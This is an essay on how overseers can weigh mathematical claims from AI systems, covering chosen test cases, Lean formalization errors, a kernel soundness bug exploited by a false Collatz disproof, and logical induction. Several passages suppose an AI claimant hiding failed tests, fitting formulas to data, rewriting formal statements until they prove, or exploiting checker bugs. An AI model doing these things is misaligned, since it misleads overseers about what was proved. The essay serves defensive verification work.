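In 2007, Baker argued that testing instances gives no support to a claim about all whole numbers. Every number people can test is small, size affects how numbers behave, and infinitely many numbers are too large to test. Gottlob Frege made a similar point in 1884, writing that position in the number series matters in a way that position in space does not.

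Franklin replies that a biased sample is weaker evidence but still evidence. Someone who has seen only white swans in Europe has some reason to think that all swans are white. (Australia has black ones, but good evidence can support a false conclusion.) Franklin points out that Baker's argument doesn't apply to modest predictions, such as that the next number will pass. He concedes that numerical evidence is less credible in mathematics than elsewhere, because a pattern may fail for a reason that applies only to huge numbers.

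Baker still thinks that small numbers are a biased sample, but he now argues that the bias makes the evidence stronger. Small numbers include many special cases, such as 2, the only even prime, and 144, the only square above 1 in the Fibonacci sequence. If a conjecture has an exception, it may well be one of these. Baker compares this with testing a supposed limit on human strength on professional athletes, who are unrepresentative but are the people most likely to exceed it. He adds that a mathematician choosing between two equally attractive conjectures would sensibly try to prove the one that had passed 1,000 tests rather than the one that had passed five.

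A skeptic can answer that small numbers test a claim severely only when an exception would come from a property that small numbers have. In Skewes's problem the exception comes from a slowly growing quantity, so no small number could have revealed it. Baker accepts that his argument fails for claims that become harder to satisfy as numbers grow. One example is the claim that no number is the sum of two cubes in three different ways, which first fails at 87,539,319.

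Under the model of the first counterexample, an overseer who thought the first failure might be in the tested range, and then found none there, has to become at least slightly more confident, so Baker's 2007 conclusion was too strong. His newer argument is a reason to favor small values of k, but it should persuade an overseer only when the conjecture is of the right kind.

### When an AI chose the cases

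Suppose the claimant shows that the formula gives the right answer for 20 numbers. If the claimant chose those numbers after seeing which ones worked, they are no evidence for the formula, because a formula that fails for half of all numbers is still right for plenty of others.

The claimant may also have chosen the formula to fit the cases. Euler noticed that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41². An AI system can try millions of formulas and report one that matches 20 known values. Those values can't test the formula, because the system would not have reported it if it hadn't matched them. The overseer needs fresh cases, chosen after the claimant has committed to an exact statement. Good choices include the smallest numbers, some large ones drawn at random, and any that are risky according to a random model.

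If the claimant says it tested a whole range and found no failures, the value of that report depends on its honesty. Let d be the chance that the tests would expose a false formula, and h the chance that the claimant would hide a failure. The likelihood ratio of a clean report is

1 / (1 − d(1 − h))

With d at 50%, the ratio is 2 if the claimant never hides failures and 1.1 if it hides 80% of them. A full log of the tests would help the overseer estimate h, the share of failures hidden. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 problems in its October release.

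The program that ran the tests could also be wrong. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show that even a small chance of a systematic fault makes very high confidence hard to reach, however many observations agree. If there is a 1% chance that the claimant's program reports a pass whether or not the formula is right, a million passes favour the formula by a likelihood ratio of at most 100. The overseer can reduce this risk by testing the program on a formula they know is wrong.

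A perfect record is suspicious when the claim allows exceptions. Suppose a claimant says that its method works 95% of the time and shows 200 successes out of 200. At that rate, an honest random sample of 200 cases would contain no failures only about once in 29,000 tries.

Testing a few cases can also reveal that a formal statement doesn't mean what the claimant says it means. Karazoupis deliberately wrote a faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, using a kind of subtraction that gives zero whenever the true answer would be negative. This made 3 + 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six of Karazoupis's checks, but trying the number 20 exposed the mistake.

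## When part of the argument is checked by computer

Karazoupis's faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture passed six checks because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if it proves the wrong thing. An overseer who receives a Lean proof has far less to worry about than one who receives 40 steps of prose, but the overseer can still doubt whether it proves the intended claim.

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that can check formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A fairly small part of Lean, called the kernel, does this checking. If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the statement written in the code follows from Lean's axioms.

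Lean's axioms are not a serious source of doubt. Logicians had already shown that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory is still consistent when extended to include infinitely many very large sets called inaccessible cardinals. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that Lean and this extended set theory have exactly the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

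With a complete Lean proof, the overseer has no steps left to sample, but the statement, the definitions it uses, the build process or the checker could still be wrong. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the claim, which an author makes in words, from the artifact, which the computer runs. A proof assistant reliably checks the artifact but doesn't check whether it matches the claim.

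### Does the Lean statement match the claim?

This is the first of four questions Kevin Buzzard set out in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His example is a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement doesn't have to be true to be well formed. Asher's *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026) shows that Anthropic's Lean proof avoids the problem by requiring a, b and c to be positive.

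Buzzard's slip would do no harm in a claimed proof, because it made the statement false and nobody could prove it. A slip that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous there, because the proof can then go through without establishing the intended claim. In a claimed disproof, the more dangerous slip is one that makes the statement too strong. Anyone could "disprove" Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem in one line by setting a, b and c to zero. An overseer should therefore check a claimed proof for missing conclusions and extra conditions, and a claimed disproof for missing conditions.

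A Lean expert can usually judge a short statement quickly, but some statements depend on many definitions. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the ones that define the sporadic groups. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right, since many mistakes in the definitions would have made the statement unprovable.

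That evidence is weaker when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof. Eigner and colleagues point out that a system judged only by whether Lean accepts its work has an incentive to keep revising the statement until it finds a version it can prove. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* describes a formalization project (2026) that guards against this by locking each Lean statement and having two reviewers other than its author approve it before anyone writes the proof.

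### The Lech example

Sometimes nobody has tried to state the paper's main theorem in Lean. Buzzard estimates that the code leaves out the main theorem for about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that come with Lean code. He adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960. Multiplicity is a whole number that measures how far a geometric shape is from being smooth at a point. Lech conjectured that it can't decrease under a certain kind of extension of the algebra describing the shape. The paper claims to prove this in full generality, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement in its own right.

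An overseer who is satisfied with the code can treat Corollary 5.4 as proved. How much this raises confidence in the full conjecture depends on how the paper uses the corollary. Suppose the main proof relies on it, and the overseer had given that proof an 80% chance of being sound, a 15% chance of failing before the corollary and a 5% chance of failing after it. The Lean proof removes the 15% risk, so confidence in the rest of the proof rises to 80/85, or about 94%. This holds even if the paper's written proof of the corollary is faulty, because the later steps only need the corollary to be true.

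If the main proof doesn't use the corollary, the Lean code checks none of the main steps. It might still confirm a consequence of the conjecture, but by Pólya's rule, this adds little support for the conjecture if the consequence was likely anyway.

### How often formal statements are wrong

The best data on careful work come from Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They spent ten months writing Lean statements, without proofs, for the main results of 50 papers published since 2020 in the Annals, one of the leading mathematics journals. They reviewed every statement in depth by hand, then had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, look for mistakes.

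| Result of the AI audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| Mistake in the Lean statement | 11 |
| Missing hypothesis in the published theorem | 7 |

Experts therefore made mistakes in 22% of the statements and missed them in their own review. With only 50 papers, the 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 35%. These were also mostly easy cases, since 36 of the 50 statements used only definitions already in Mathlib. Browning and colleagues fixed the mistakes before releasing the dataset, and nobody has reported another since.

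The seven missing hypotheses made the theorems false as printed, though nearly all the omissions were trivial. One theorem gives an upper limit that includes the logarithm of a whole number. If that number is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the theorem would require a positive probability to be at most zero. A literal translation would be faithful to the paper but impossible to prove. Browning and colleagues instead corrected such statements to match what the authors meant, and asked them when this was unclear.

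Formal Conjectures, a collection of mostly open problems written in Lean, had 3,604 statements by October 2, 2026, and its maintainers had accepted 511 fixes for statements that didn't correctly express the intended mathematics. That is about 14 fixes per 100 statements. The share of statements with errors could be lower or higher, because some statements may have needed several fixes and others may contain mistakes that nobody has found.

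Models can make fewer mistakes on easier material. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a test for problems that have exactly one right answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. The test flagged 1.8% of the statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged 5.4% of those written by models that anyone can download, although only 46% of those statements had any answer with a proof that Lean accepted. These figures are lower limits on the share of faulty statements, because a faulty statement can still have a single provable answer.

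AI reviewers can help check whether a formal statement matches the claim it is supposed to express, but they aren't reliable enough to be the only check. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 197 passages from real Lean projects, each paired with its intended claim. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged correctly whether the two matched 82.7% of the time. Its published scores imply that it caught 92 of the 110 mismatches and wrongly flagged 16 of the 87 good translations. It was therefore about five times as likely to pass a good translation as a bad one, so a pass would raise the probability that a statement is faithful from 78% to 95%. The true ratio could be higher or lower, because another OpenAI model supplied most of the reference answers and people reviewed only the uncertain ones.

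No software can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that this task is, in general, harder than any problem an algorithm can solve. People can still correctly translate particular theorems into a form a computer can check, but the result means that when a sentence has two reasonable readings, someone who knows what the claim is for has to choose between them.

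### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of a conjecture Alain Connes proposed around 1980. Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group, and different groups sometimes give the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this never happens when a group meets two conditions, known as ICC and property (T). OpenAI's model constructed different groups with the same algebra, and the proof checker Lean verified its proof that these groups meet both conditions.

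J. L. Nielsen posted an objection the next day. 梦晨 (2026) reported in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of code and argued that one of the groups meets neither condition. Nielsen suggested that the code might define property (T) incorrectly, prove it for only part of the group, or use a different group from the one OpenAI described. He had not verified whether a second group in the construction was ICC. theHigherGeometer noted in September that Nielsen had also written his objections in Lean and had concluded in his abstract that the conjecture remained open.

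Lean had now accepted OpenAI's proof that the groups meet the conditions and Nielsen's proof that one of them doesn't. Unless the checker or the axioms are at fault, the two proofs can't be about the same groups with the same definitions, so at least one of them doesn't match its author's description. Running Lean again can't show which one, so someone has to compare the definitions.

*ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) disproved the conjecture with a different pair of groups. GPT-5.6 Sol found most of the construction, and Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. So Nielsen was wrong that the conjecture remained open, even if his objection to OpenAI's groups was correct. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as meeting both conditions, which is some evidence against the objection, although Zhou's proof doesn't depend on those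 groups.

### Does the code compile?

Answering Buzzard's second question can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. He ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because a Lean file can run other commands while it compiles and could in theory delete the user's files.

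Code that compiles under one release of Lean may not compile under a later one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's mathematical claims. Two had stopped compiling under newer releases, and the site repaired them without changing any statements. Such a failure is not evidence against a theorem, but a claimant should specify which version of Lean is needed to repeat the check.

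### Does the code prove the theorem as stated?

A Lean project can compile without proving its main theorem. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the file still compiles, with a warning. They can also add an axiom that assumes the hard part. In a large project, the theorem that is proved may differ slightly from the one readers examined.

A tool called Comparator deals with these problems. The overseer, or somebody else they trust, puts the statement in one file, and the claimant puts the proof in another. According to Comparator's entry on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user names the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. The allowed axioms are usually three standard ones. Comparator then checks that the claimant has proved exactly those theorems using only those axioms. It can't check whether the overseer's file states the right theorem, so it is most useful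 after someone has reviewed that file.

### A false disproof that passed the kernel

Buzzard's last question is whether the code exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes a proof that did. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help, and the kernel accepted it. The kernel lacked a necessary check, and someone who exploited this bug could have made it accept any statement.

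Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, which was not in the logic behind Lean. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, a separately written checker. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but Kumar had used a week-old version with a different bug. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug by the time Gopinathan reported the one in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), therefore urge anyone worried about malicious proofs to update both Lean and nanoda.

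The developers then tightened the kernel's checks and added tests based on the exploit. OpenAI helped them search for more bugs with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, and they fixed the several bugs it found. The online version of Comparator now runs nanoda by default, and the developers update nanoda daily.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October, Lean included four other kernels, and users could run a proof through all of them with a single command. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that the set theory behind it is consistent. Claude wrote that proof under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause a wrong result, so the developers also made a version in another programming language that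 uses a different compiler.

### What independent checkers add

A second checker helps more when it shares fewer bugs with the first. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the kernel wrongly accepted a proof, and another checker would catch nine out of ten such mistakes. If both accept the proof, there is about a 0.05% chance that both are wrong. A checker that copies the kernel's code may catch far fewer mistakes. One of Lean's alternative checkers, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel in July because its developer had carried over the relevant code.

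In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and in the Collatz case nanoda failed too. But two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the additional kernel bugs found with OpenAI's help. Those bugs turned up in a deliberate search rather than in somebody's claimed theorem, so Paulson's point about the historical record may still stand, but they show that nanoda can catch mistakes the kernel misses.

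The risk that a checker accepts a false proof also depends on who or what wrote the proof. An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger an obscure bug in the way needed to make a false theorem pass. A system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find such a bug, though Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being told to. Anyone overseeing such a system should use several up-to-date checkers.

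### Which check to do next

Suppose the claimant returns with a complete Lean proof of the formula. The overseer thinks there is a 95% chance that the Lean statement matches the claim and a 99.5% chance that the checker was right to accept the proof. If these are independent, the chance that Lean has established the claim is

0.95 × 0.995 ≈ 0.945

The table shows how much various further checks would help if the proof passed them.

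| Further check | Statement matches | Checker is right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Second checker that catches 90% of wrong acceptances | 95% | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| Statement review with a likelihood ratio of 2 | 97.4% | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| Statement review with a likelihood ratio of 5 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% |

Even a perfect second checker could raise the figure only to 95%. A review of the formal statement can raise it more, as long as the review's likelihood ratio is above about 1.1. The overseer should therefore spend the next hour on the statement, preferably with a reviewer who works differently from the last one. The overseer can also quickly test the statement on small cases.

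Similarly, six kernels accepted all 26 of Artificial Wasteland's files, but AI agents that compared the files with the site's text found 13 places where the claims in the text went beyond what the files prove.

Experts had already reviewed the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, so most of the remaining doubt was about the proof checker, and it made sense to run more than one. An overseer should treat a result as proved once experts have checked its full statement, including the definitions it depends on, and several current checkers have accepted a proof that uses only the standard axioms.

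### Can machine checking replace understanding?

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published an influential objection to computer-checked proofs of software. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which people read the proof, explain it to colleagues, use the result in other work and notice when something doesn't fit. Nobody does this with a long, tedious proof that only a machine will check. They also pointed out that people start from an informal idea of what a program should do, so the step from that idea to a formal specification must be informal.

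Their second point still holds, since it is the problem of statement fidelity. The first is less convincing as an argument about whether a theorem is true, because the social process can fail for years, as it did with Voevodsky's false theorem. Boldt (2026) argues in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* that a formalized proof is much more likely to be correct than a long, unfamiliar argument in prose, and easier to check. But Boldt thinks that people who publish AI-generated results have a duty to explain them, because a machine check doesn't show why a theorem is true.

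People who work on formalization share some of the concern. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

Formalization also leaves the community with less to read. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites an analysis by Kallel and El Louadi of another release of AI-written results, where the statements people had to audit were a small fraction of the code. Tau Ceti, an AI-written library that extends Mathlib, uses a version of the social process for the part that people still have to read. Its developers distrust every new AI-written definition at first, and come to trust it as reviewers try to find fault with it and later theorems use it successfully.

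## Logical induction as a standard for confidence before proof

Suppose a proof of the overseer's formula exists, but the overseer has read only part of it and is 88% sure that the formula is true. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because a claim can't be more probable than anything it implies. A provable formula is implied by every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the overseer should be as sure of the formula as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience, because only someone who had already worked out every consequence of the axioms could meet it.

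The usual argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, called a Dutch book. A bookmaker who has the full proof can pay the overseer 88 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the formula is true, for a certain gain of 12 cents. But the overseer loses only because the bookmaker knows more mathematics, so the loss is little evidence that the overseer is irrational.

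### Hacking and Gaifman

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to obey the theory of personal probability, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, from the same year, proposes holding people only to the implications they know about. Under this proposal, an overseer who hasn't worked out that step 22 implies step 23 may give step 23 a lower probability than step 22, and has to correct this only after seeing the implication.

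*Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (Gaifman, 2004) also weakens the demand that a reasoner's probabilities be consistent. They have to be consistent only across a limited set of sentences, as judged by deductions that stay within that set.

Either approach allows the overseer to be 88% sure, but also 20% or 99% sure, so neither determines what probability a statement should have before anyone has proved it.

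### A market in unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner posts a price for each share every day and must buy and sell at those prices. A price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%.

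The bets are settled by a "deductive process", a program that publishes a growing list of proved statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Someone's shares are valued under every way of labeling statements true or false that is consistent with the list, where consistency is judged using only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Suppose someone pays $5 for ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining labeling, even if nobody ever proves A or B separately.

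The traders are also programs. Each day a trader reads all the prices so far, including that day's, and places orders. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could always profit from a statement such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents" by buying it at any price below 50 cents and selling it at any other price. A trader with continuous orders can't switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it does neither.

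A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains have no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a reasoner who meets it is called a logical inductor. The bookmaker's 12-cent gain from one formula doesn't violate the criterion. But if the overseer priced 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day and, once the proof was on the list, gain 50 cents a day.

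### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion. Their proof starts with a single trader and a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit whichever statements are true. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, for a total of at most $1 over all days.

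To deal with infinitely many traders, the algorithm combines them into one. It puts each trader on a budget by scaling down any order that could lose too much. It then merges the budgeted traders into a "trading firm", adding more of them each day. The firm would exploit the market if any efficient trader could, so the algorithm sets prices that the firm can't exploit.

The algorithm searches for prices by brute force. For each candidate set of prices, it calculates the firm's gain under every true-or-false labeling of the statements the firm trades, and 40 statements have about a trillion labelings. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result theoretically interesting but impractical.

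### What the theorems guarantee

Pₙ(A) is the price of statement A on day n. By the convergence theorem, Pₙ(A) approaches a limit for every A, because if the price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limits obey the ordinary rules of probability and equal 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every refutable one, so a logical inductor is logically omniscient in the limit.

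A much cruder reasoner could also get every provable statement right in the end, by pricing everything at zero and changing a price to $1 when the proof appeared. Provability induction is the theorem about prices before the proofs arrive. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of provable statements A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, then

Pₙ(Aₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

This holds however long the proofs take to appear. Suppose a very slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The statement "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, and running the program on n would prove it, though that could take centuries. For large n, a logical inductor prices the statement near $1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough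 of the earlier ones.

The calibration theorem covers any sequence that an efficient program can write out, provided each statement in it is provable or refutable. Take the statements whose price on their own day is between a and b, and suppose there are infinitely many of them. If the share that are true converges, it converges to a number from a to b. If that share never settles down, it still keeps returning arbitrarily close to that range. (The formal version gives partial weight to prices near a and b.)

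The theorem called unbiasedness from feedback gives a stronger guarantee but also requires that an efficient program can find out whether each statement was true before the reasoner has to price the next. The average difference between price and truth then tends to zero, even on a subsequence chosen efficiently using the market's own prices.

A theorem on self-trust is relevant to Hume's worry that doubts about one's own reasoning accumulate without end. Roughly, if a logical inductor learned that its future price for a statement would be above 95 cents, its price today would be at least 95 cents. Similarly, an overseer who is sure that a fuller check will leave them 95% confident has no reason to stay at 75% until then.

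### Lemmas priced at 0.7

Suppose an AI system's proofs contain many lemmas, or intermediate results, of one recognizable kind. An overseer gives each a 0.7 probability of being right, and mathematicians later confirm 90% of them. A trader who buys a share in every lemma, paying 70 cents for a share that pays $1 if the lemma is confirmed, gains an average of 20 cents per share.

To exploit the overseer, the trader also has to limit its losses. Suppose it starts with $1, spends 7% of its money on each lemma, and waits for the result before buying again. A confirmed lemma multiplies its money by 1.03, and a failed one multiplies it by 0.93. After 100 lemmas, 90 of them right, the trader has

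1.03⁹⁰ × 0.93¹⁰ ≈ $6.92

The trader cannot lose more than its first dollar, and its money grows without limit if the pattern continues. The overseer has to raise the price to meet the criterion. At 0.85 the trader would still gain 0.05 per lemma, and at any price above 0.9 another trader could profit by selling, so the price has to approach 0.9.

A trader may still be able to exploit a single price of 0.9. Suppose half the lemmas are routine calculations, and 98% of these are right, while the other half rely on outside theorems, and 82% of those are right. An overseer who priced every lemma at 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated, but a trader could gain an average of 0.08 per lemma by buying the routine ones and selling the others. Pricing the two groups at 0.98 and 0.82 would remove this profit.

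Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence pseudorandom if no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different success rate. They prove that the price then approaches the overall rate.

### What an overseer can take from this

An overseer can use the idea without running the algorithm. If someone can name a simple rule that would have kept making money by betting at the overseer's past probabilities, the overseer should change how they set probabilities. A rule found only by searching through thousands may have worked by luck, so the overseer should test it on new claims first.

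The theorems can't establish whether 75% is the right figure for the 40-step proof today, because they cover only what happens eventually and put no useful limit on how long it takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still satisfy the criterion. So if an overseer has to make a decision this week that depends on one claim, the criterion allows any probability for that claim. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the team's shorter account, calls logical induction a partial solution.

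The guarantees also depend on feedback. In the theory, the deductive process eventually settles every provable or refutable statement. In practice, people rarely return to the 35 steps they left unread, so an overseer's record may contain only the steps somebody thought worth checking. Those steps could have a quite different success rate from the rest.

Even complete feedback can mislead when many results share a cause. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the statements in each cluster are all true or all false depending on one distant digit of π. Someone who can't predict the digits should give each statement a probability of 50%. But if the fourth cluster is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 statements are true, and 50% looks badly wrong even though the record contains only four independent results.

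The criterion also limits how much checked cases can raise confidence in a general claim. If the claim has no proof, its price stays below $1 even in the limit. For the slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the price of each new case approaches $1, but the price of the claim about all inputs doesn't. In 1964 Gaifman proposed that belief in a general claim should approach certainty as the reasoner sees all its cases. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit.

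### The presumption of independence

Logical induction needs a long series of similar claims. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a way to estimate the probability of a single claim from its own structure. If a reasoner has estimates for A and B but knows nothing about how they are related, the default is

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

The reasoner revises this estimate after noticing a connection. Number theorists have long argued this way, as in the random model of Goldbach's conjecture.

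One of the paper's examples is Fermat's equation for fourth powers, a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴. Let a be at least as large as b, so that the sum is above a⁴ and no greater than 2a⁴. That range contains a⁴ whole numbers. Of these, a have the form a⁴ + b⁴, and about 0.19a are fourth powers. If the two properties are unrelated, the expected number of whole numbers with both is about

a × 0.19a / a⁴ = 0.19 / a²

The number of fourth powers must be a whole number, so Christiano and colleagues round 0.19a down, which makes the estimated chance of a solution zero for any a below 6. Combining the chances for all values of a from 6 up gives a 2.8% probability that the equation has a solution. They then revise this figure as they notice more structure.

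| What the reasoner notices | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| Only how common each kind of number is | 2.8% |
| No solution has a = 6 | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by a whole number gives another, so only solutions without a common factor need counting | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers always leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

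The revision for a = 6 comes from a direct check. The only fourth power in the range is 7⁴, or 2,401, and subtracting 6⁴ leaves 1,105, which is not a fourth power. (The paper places 1,105 between 4⁴ and 5⁴. It is actually between 5⁴ and 6⁴, but the error doesn't affect the result.) Checking a modest number of further cases lowers the chance of a solution to about 0.01%. Fermat proved that there are no solutions.

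The same method fails for cubes. It gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution, and it predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. An algebraic identity turns any solution into larger ones, and careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

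Christiano and colleagues stress that these probabilities account for chance but not for connections that nobody has noticed yet. An overseer has to allow for such connections separately, and in the case of cubes, that allowance would have mattered far more than the estimate.

### An estimator nobody has built

Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes a statement and any set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They call this a heuristic estimator. Its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates. It should also be consistent with proofs, ignore irrelevant or repeated arguments, and treat quantities as independent unless an argument suggests a connection. They knew of no program that does all of this.

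The difficulty appears even in tiny logical circuits. In one example, a circuit has three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Treating all its components as independent gives a 47% chance that the output is 1. The true chance is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because two of the components share an input.

Valid arguments can also move an estimate the wrong way. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the overseer's best guess for their sum is 0. A claimant proves that A is +1, which raises the guess to 1. But the claimant knows that B and C are both −1 and doesn't mention it. The true sum is −1, so a correct proof has made the overseer's estimate worse. An overseer who sees only the parts of an argument the claimant chose to show can be misled in the same way.

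### The no-coincidence principle

According to Gowers's no-coincidence principle, if a statement is true although a heuristic estimate made it look almost impossible, there must be a reason. In the terms of *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it to a suitable estimator. The paper also argues that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, which is similar to requiring that no trader can keep profiting from an overseer's prices. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) studies estimators for circuits and notes that few people have tried to formalize the rules of heuristic argument, although mathematicians use such arguments all the time.

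In 2025 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Neyman and Xu had written their paper, turned the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which each output comes from exactly one input. The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Such a circuit might never turn an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and one in 1,024 of all possible outputs does too. A random circuit should therefore turn one into the other about 1,024 times, and the chance that it never does is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

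The conjecture is that an efficient program could check explanations of this pattern. For every circuit with the pattern, the program would accept some reasonably short explanation, while for 99% of random circuits it would accept no explanation. An accepted explanation might not be a proof, because the program may also accept one for a few circuits that lack the pattern.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes using neural networks in place of circuits. It shows that very wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs if their activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies) averages zero over normally distributed inputs. A striking pattern in the outputs of such a network would then need an explanation.

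When a formula keeps passing tests that it seemed likely to fail, the principle gives an overseer a reason to ask why. There may be an explanation even if the formula is sometimes wrong, as in Skewes's problem.

### Pricing the unread steps

An overseer who has read five of the 40 steps can use both approaches for the other 35. Suppose 99% of similar steps in the past were right. As logical induction recommends, the overseer can use that record to assign a probability to each step, but the record doesn't give the probability that all 35 are right. To estimate that, the overseer can presume independence and multiply the individual probabilities, which gives 70%, then raise the estimate after noticing that some of the steps share a definition.

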